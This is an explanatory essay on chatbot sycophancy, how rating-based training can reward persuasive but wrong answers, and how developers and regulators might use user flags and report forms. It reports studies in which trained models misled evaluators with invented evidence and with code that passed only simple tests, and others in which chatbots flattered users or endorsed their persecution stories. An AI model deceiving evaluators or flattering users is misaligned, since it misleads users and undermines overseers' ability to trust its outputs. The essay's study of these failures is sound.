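Training on ratings could also make errors harder to spot, because a chatbot can earn a high score for an answer that only seems right as well as for one that is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

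People judged each model's output from before and after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators with experience in reading and answering questions had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students who could program in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output.

| Task and reward signal | Before training | After training |
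|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, score for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' hit rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. The models had barely become more accurate, but their mistakes had changed. The story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

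A later review casts doubt on the results for stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct. Training could therefore make the chatbot's answers sound more persuasive but not make them more accurate.

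When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena choices, a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The newer model learned little when they shortened the stories again, so access to the full text seems to explain most of the gain. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human evaluators. The original researchers told them they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had the full stories either.

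The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of the effects of ordinary training. They do fit the narrower claim that training rewards persuasion when whoever scores the answers has no access to the facts. Lay raters are often in that position, as when they judge medical advice or unfamiliar history without looking anything up.

### Better ratings

One remedy is to help raters check facts, for example by showing them search results. Even a modest improvement could have a large effect on training. If help raised each rater's chance of picking the better answer from 45% to 55%, a majority of 101 raters would be right 84% of the time instead of 16%. Sharma and colleagues recommend assisting raters but didn't test it, and none of the studies covered here trained a chatbot on ratings from people who had such help.

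Making raters check a fact has had mixed results. In a second version of each experiment, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues made people choose an answer and then judge whether a sentence from it was true, with a 30-second wait if they got it wrong. Preference for unmarked text fell from 60.1% to 51%, but preference for the confident falsehood fell only from 69.6% to 68.25%. Checking can help raters who haven't noticed an error, but it does little for those who know about it and prefer the answer anyway.

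**Asking later.** Another approach is to collect ratings once people know how the advice turned out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But waiting may not be enough. Another study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it. People with the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral version did. Yet they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), which a rating of the chatbot wouldn't reveal.

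Raters need to see the result of the advice, not just wait longer before rating it. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method based on this idea. A real or simulated user acts on the chatbot's suggestion, for example by buying a product. A model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the product does what the buyer wanted, and the evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. A chatbot that raises false hopes should then get a lower rating when the product disappoints. The method depends on a realistic simulation, which is easier to produce for a purchase than for a quarrel, where the chatbot's advice may change how both people behave for months.

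Developers can also keep the same ratings and change how the reward model scores answers. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that Claude 2's reward model was scoring. Answers chosen with these scores were less sycophantic than those chosen with the ordinary scores. The change needed no new ratings, which suggests that the reward model had learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

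A more direct correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the egg example, this penalty equals the difference in scores, 0.20. The trained chatbot would still say "a month" 20% of the time, as it did before training, so the existing sycophancy would remain.

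Their result is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Such a penalty is hard to apply correctly because the system has to recognise both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. Penalising all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. A chatbot might also learn to agree in ways the system fails to detect, such as by choosing only the facts that suit the user.

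Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a wider range of annotators and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting. This is plausible because raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters.

AI models can replace human raters, and their preferences sometimes differ from people's. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues asked ChatGPT to choose in place of their participants, it picked the honest "I don't know" 70.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for people. But AI raters have their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, found that reward models favor vague answers.

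The instructions that AI raters follow can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each of 20 values picked because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Models trained to follow a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained on its opposite. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, models trained to follow a value agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites for some values and less often for others.

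## What can users' reports tell a developer or regulator?

Developers can also use feedback to monitor a chatbot after release, whether or not they train the chatbot on that feedback. The simplest report is a flag, a user's mark that a particular answer is bad. A flag can lead a developer to a fault that its own tests missed. Its usefulness depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how well users can tell when it is.

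### The value of a flag

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on common voter questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

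The test measured answers, not how voters reacted to them, so the flag rates here are assumptions. Suppose users flag 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If 14% of 10,000 answers are wrong, users correctly flag 280 of the 1,400 wrong answers and mistakenly flag 172 of the 8,600 right ones, so about 62% of flags are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

hp / [hp + f(1 − p)],

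where p is the share of answers that are wrong, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the same flag rates to chatbots that make more or fewer errors.

| Share of answers wrong | Correct flags per 10,000 answers | Mistaken flags | Share of flags correct | Wrong answers nobody flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 667 | 133 | 83% | 2,667 |
| 14% | 280 | 172 | 62% | 1,120 |
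| One in ten | 200 | 180 | 53% | 800 |
| 1% | 20 | 198 | 9% | 80 |

The first and third rows use Gardner's error rates for Claude and ChatGPT on voting questions. In every row, 80% of the errors go unreported. The number of flags is also a poor measure of progress. When the share of wrong answers falls from 14% to 1%, errors drop by 93%, but flags drop only by about half, from 452 to 218, because most of the remaining flags are on right answers.

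The assumed rates are probably generous. They imply a discrimination (d′) of about 1.2, close to what unwarned readers achieved with major errors in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. For minor errors, those readers' d′ was 0.70. At that level, users who flagged 2% of right answers would flag only about 9% of wrong ones. If 14% of answers were wrong, about 42% of their flags would be correct. These lower figures may be more realistic for questions about voting, because a wrong registration deadline looks just like a right one.

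A developer who compares flags with an audit also has to decide whether leaving out useful information counts as an error. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another test of voting information, 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Most of the other flawed answers left out something useful, such as a deadline.

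Flags become much more useful when many people see the same answer. Suppose 100 users see an answer and each decides independently whether to flag it. A wrong answer would get about 20 flags and a right one about two. If the developer investigated only answers with at least eight flags, it would catch nearly all the wrong ones. More than nine in ten of the answers it investigated would be wrong, even if only 1% of all answers were. This could work for common questions about voting, but not for answers that repeat a misconception most users share, because few users would flag them.

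### Flags on flattering answers

If users can't tell sycophantic replies from balanced ones, they flag both at the same rate. When h equals f, the formula gives p, the share of all replies that are sycophantic. A developer who investigated the flagged replies would therefore find no more sycophancy than in a random sample, and collecting more flags wouldn't change that.

Flags could even be misleading. Suppose 30% of replies are sycophantic and the rest are balanced. Because users dislike being contradicted, they might flag 1% of the sycophantic replies but 3% of the balanced ones. Only one in eight flagged replies would then be sycophantic.

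In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude endorsed users' stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

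These categories are broader than sycophancy, and people who press rating buttons may differ from those who don't. The result still suggests that a developer shouldn't take approval as a sign that nothing is wrong, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also showed. Some users did object later, telling Claude that they regretted sending messages it had drafted. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

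Trends in ratings are also hard to interpret. In the rated conversations, potential for distortion seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't say whether Claude changed, users came to trust it more, or different people started giving feedback.

### How often people give feedback

Most users rarely press a feedback button. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025 and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public website where an AI system reviews papers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. The website's users were probably researchers, so neither figure describes lay readers.

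If 14% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and users rated only 0.6% of answers, they could flag at most about 4% of the wrong ones, even if every rating went to a wrong answer. Rare flags can still be accurate. If users flagged 2% of wrong answers and 0.2% of right ones, a tenth of the rates assumed earlier, 62% of flags would still be correct at a 14% error rate, but 98% of the errors would go unreported.

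People also give feedback in the conversation itself, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations. That study covered only 109 conversations and used a much broader definition of feedback, which included rephrasing a request or asking for more detail. Rephrasing may mean that the answer was bad or that the user's first question was badly put.

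*Feedback by Design* interviewed 16 people to learn why feedback is rare. Some had little experience with chatbots for complex tasks and hadn't known they could give feedback. Others knew an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. Several judged answers by a quick "gut check", and many just started a new chat or did the work themselves. A developer who sees no complaints from these people can't assume they were satisfied.

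Software can search conversations for signs of dissatisfaction that users never reported. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, which gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns. In a check of 50 messages of each kind, the model's labels matched people's 75% of the time. But Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Finding complaints by their content is harder. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none.

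### What users write

The largest collection of complaints about made-up facts comes from app stores. For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between 2022 and 2024. They used keywords to narrow these to about 20,000, and two researchers read 1,000 that an algorithm had ranked as promising. In 350, users clearly described what the researchers counted as a hallucination.

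Of these 350 reports, 38% described factual errors, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant output, and 15% invented things such as sources or product features. One user complained that a recipe app had made up a spice called "solar-salt". The label was broad, since the second group included irrelevant answers, which needn't be false. None of the seven categories covered flattery. The search was unlikely to find any, because it used phrases such as "wrong info" and "makes no sense", which a user who enjoyed being flattered would have no reason to write.

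The study can't show how common such complaints are. Massenon and colleagues give a figure of 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000, but they read only 1,000 of those reviews. The reviews with hallucination reports averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI. Some of that gap comes from the ranking algorithm, which favoured low ratings and negative language. The researchers confirmed what users had reported, but not whether the original answers were wrong. Some users may have mistaken irrelevance for falsehood, as crowdworkers have.

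*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) also found that users reported invented facts, along with overconfident answers and misread requests. Users can often spot a misread request easily because they know what they meant to ask.

Many complaints in chats concern one person's preferences rather than a fault in the answer. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may later say it should be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model sorted negative feedback from real conversations and judged 47.9% of it relevant to anyone asking the same question. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86%.

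Praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot either because it had gone along with improper requests or to encourage it to continue. A developer who counted this praise as a sign of good answers would record a safety failure as a success.

### Useful complaints that AI may reject

Specific complaints can help fix an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers to difficult questions, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing safety condition in a line of code. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it.

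With feedback from real conversations, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because another model's judgments of whether each problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with people's (κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

The researchers then looked at planted errors that a model had fixed only with feedback. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the corrected answer and the one still containing the error. Gemini chose the corrected answer 81% of the time for the smaller model's answers but only 55% for the larger model's. Developers who use AI to screen reports could therefore reject good complaints, especially about errors that are hard for models to find on their own. Checking a sample of rejected reports by hand would show how often this happens.

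### What officials have asked for

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about harmful chatbot conversations. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), they asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), adds that companies must keep monitoring their products after release. Neither account mentions a specific duty to collect users' reports of sycophancy.

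Such a duty would be a weak safeguard on its own. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, the letter describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by tailoring its answers to exploit the people who evaluate it. Users see only the answers, so they can't observe what the model is pursuing. A company could truthfully tell a regulator that it had received very few complaints about flattery while its chatbot flattered millions of people.

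Rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act is beginning to require incident reports, and defines an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A suicide that a chatbot helped to provoke would clearly count, but a user who never apologised to a friend because a chatbot took their side is unlikely to report anything, since they still think they were right.

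Regulators could ask companies for test results as well as complaint counts. Tests for sycophancy should check whether a model's answers change when users state opposite views, using questions the company didn't choose.

### Who can supply the missing evidence?

Users can describe what happened, but someone else often has to establish what was wrong. The table suggests how to divide the work.

| Failure | What the user can supply | Who could supply the rest | Evidence so far |
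|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | The doubtful claim and any source that contradicts it | Fact-checkers | Researchers have checked samples of voting answers, but those weren't answers that users had flagged |
| Sycophancy | The conversation and the opinion they gave | Opposite-view tests or uninvolved readers | Researchers have run opposite-view tests on models, but the use of either method on users' reports is untested |
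| Emptiness | What they needed to know | Trained editors, or readers comparing two answers | Both methods have had small trials, but not for handling users' reports |

Suppose a developer can fact-check 1,000 answers. At the flag rates assumed earlier, if 14% of all answers were wrong, 1,000 flagged answers would contain about 620 errors, compared with 140 in a random sample. If 1% were wrong, the flagged answers would contain about 92 errors and the random sample about 10. Checking flagged answers is therefore an efficient way to find errors to fix. But only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong, to within about two percentage points if the true rate is 14%. It also includes errors that users missed, which are likely to be the most convincing ones.

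The developer could run opposite-view tests on real conversations. It should choose the conversations at random rather than by flags, and add more about relationships, lifestyle and health, where *Who's in Charge?* found more potential for distortion. It would need users' permission or a way to protect their privacy.

Uninvolved readers could help assess a chatbot's replies about quarrels, where reversing the user's opinion may not be enough. If they saw both the reply to the user and the reply to the imagined opponent, they could judge whether the two were consistent without deciding who was right.

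**Editors and paired answers.** Since professional editors agreed more on faulty passages than on whole texts, a developer might learn more by asking them to mark passages that don't address the user's need than by asking for an overall verdict. Alternatively, it could generate a more specific version of an answer and ask several readers which version helps more. Lay readers could choose, but a fact-checker would have to check the added detail.

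### What should a report form ask?

A form that asks users to choose between "false", "flattering" and "vague" asks for a diagnosis they may get wrong. It could ask what they observed instead:

| Instead of | Ask |
|---|---|
| "Did the chatbot make something up?" | "Which sentence do you doubt, and what did you compare it with?" |
| "Was the chatbot flattering you?" | "Did you say what you thought before it answered?" |
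| "Was the answer too vague?" | "What did you want to know that the answer didn't tell you?" |

Someone who asked a chatbot how long boiled eggs keep could report that they suggested a month, the chatbot agreed, and they later read on a food-safety website that the limit is a week. They wouldn't need to decide whether this was sycophancy or confabulation, because the developer could test for both.

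Feedback from simple buttons can be ambiguous. On the website that reviews papers, users marked 41% of the comments they had voted down as "resolved", compared with 24% of those they had voted up. The researchers suspect that some people used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

The form should also accept reports about old answers. A voter may not discover that a deadline was wrong until they try to register, and someone who followed relationship advice may regret it weeks later. They couldn't report these problems if the button appeared only beside the latest answer.

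Developers also need technical details that users may not know. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Developers need to know the version too, and whether the person used a website, an app or the programming interface. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

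The voting test shows why the access route matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the programming interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. A chatbot's own report button could record the version and access route automatically, so users would only have to describe the answer.

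Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It has six required fields, shows further questions depending on the first answers, and can send one report to several organisations. They consulted 49 experts and had security researchers and red teamers (people who attack systems to find flaws) use it to report real flaws. These people know far more about AI than most chatbot users.

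*Feedback by Design* is the closest test with ordinary feedback. Twenty people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a version that let them highlight passages, compare answers side by side and get help with wording their feedback. They gave more feedback, and of higher quality, with the second version. But they were trying to improve a draft, not report an error. They also had all the features at once, so the study can't show which ones helped.

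Asking ordinary users for observations instead of diagnoses is untested. Researchers could show people answers with known faults, then ask half the people to choose from a list of faults and the other half to answer questions like those in the table. Trained reviewers would then try to identify each fault from the report alone. The test should also include answers without faults, because a form that makes complaining easier may also lead to more mistaken complaints.
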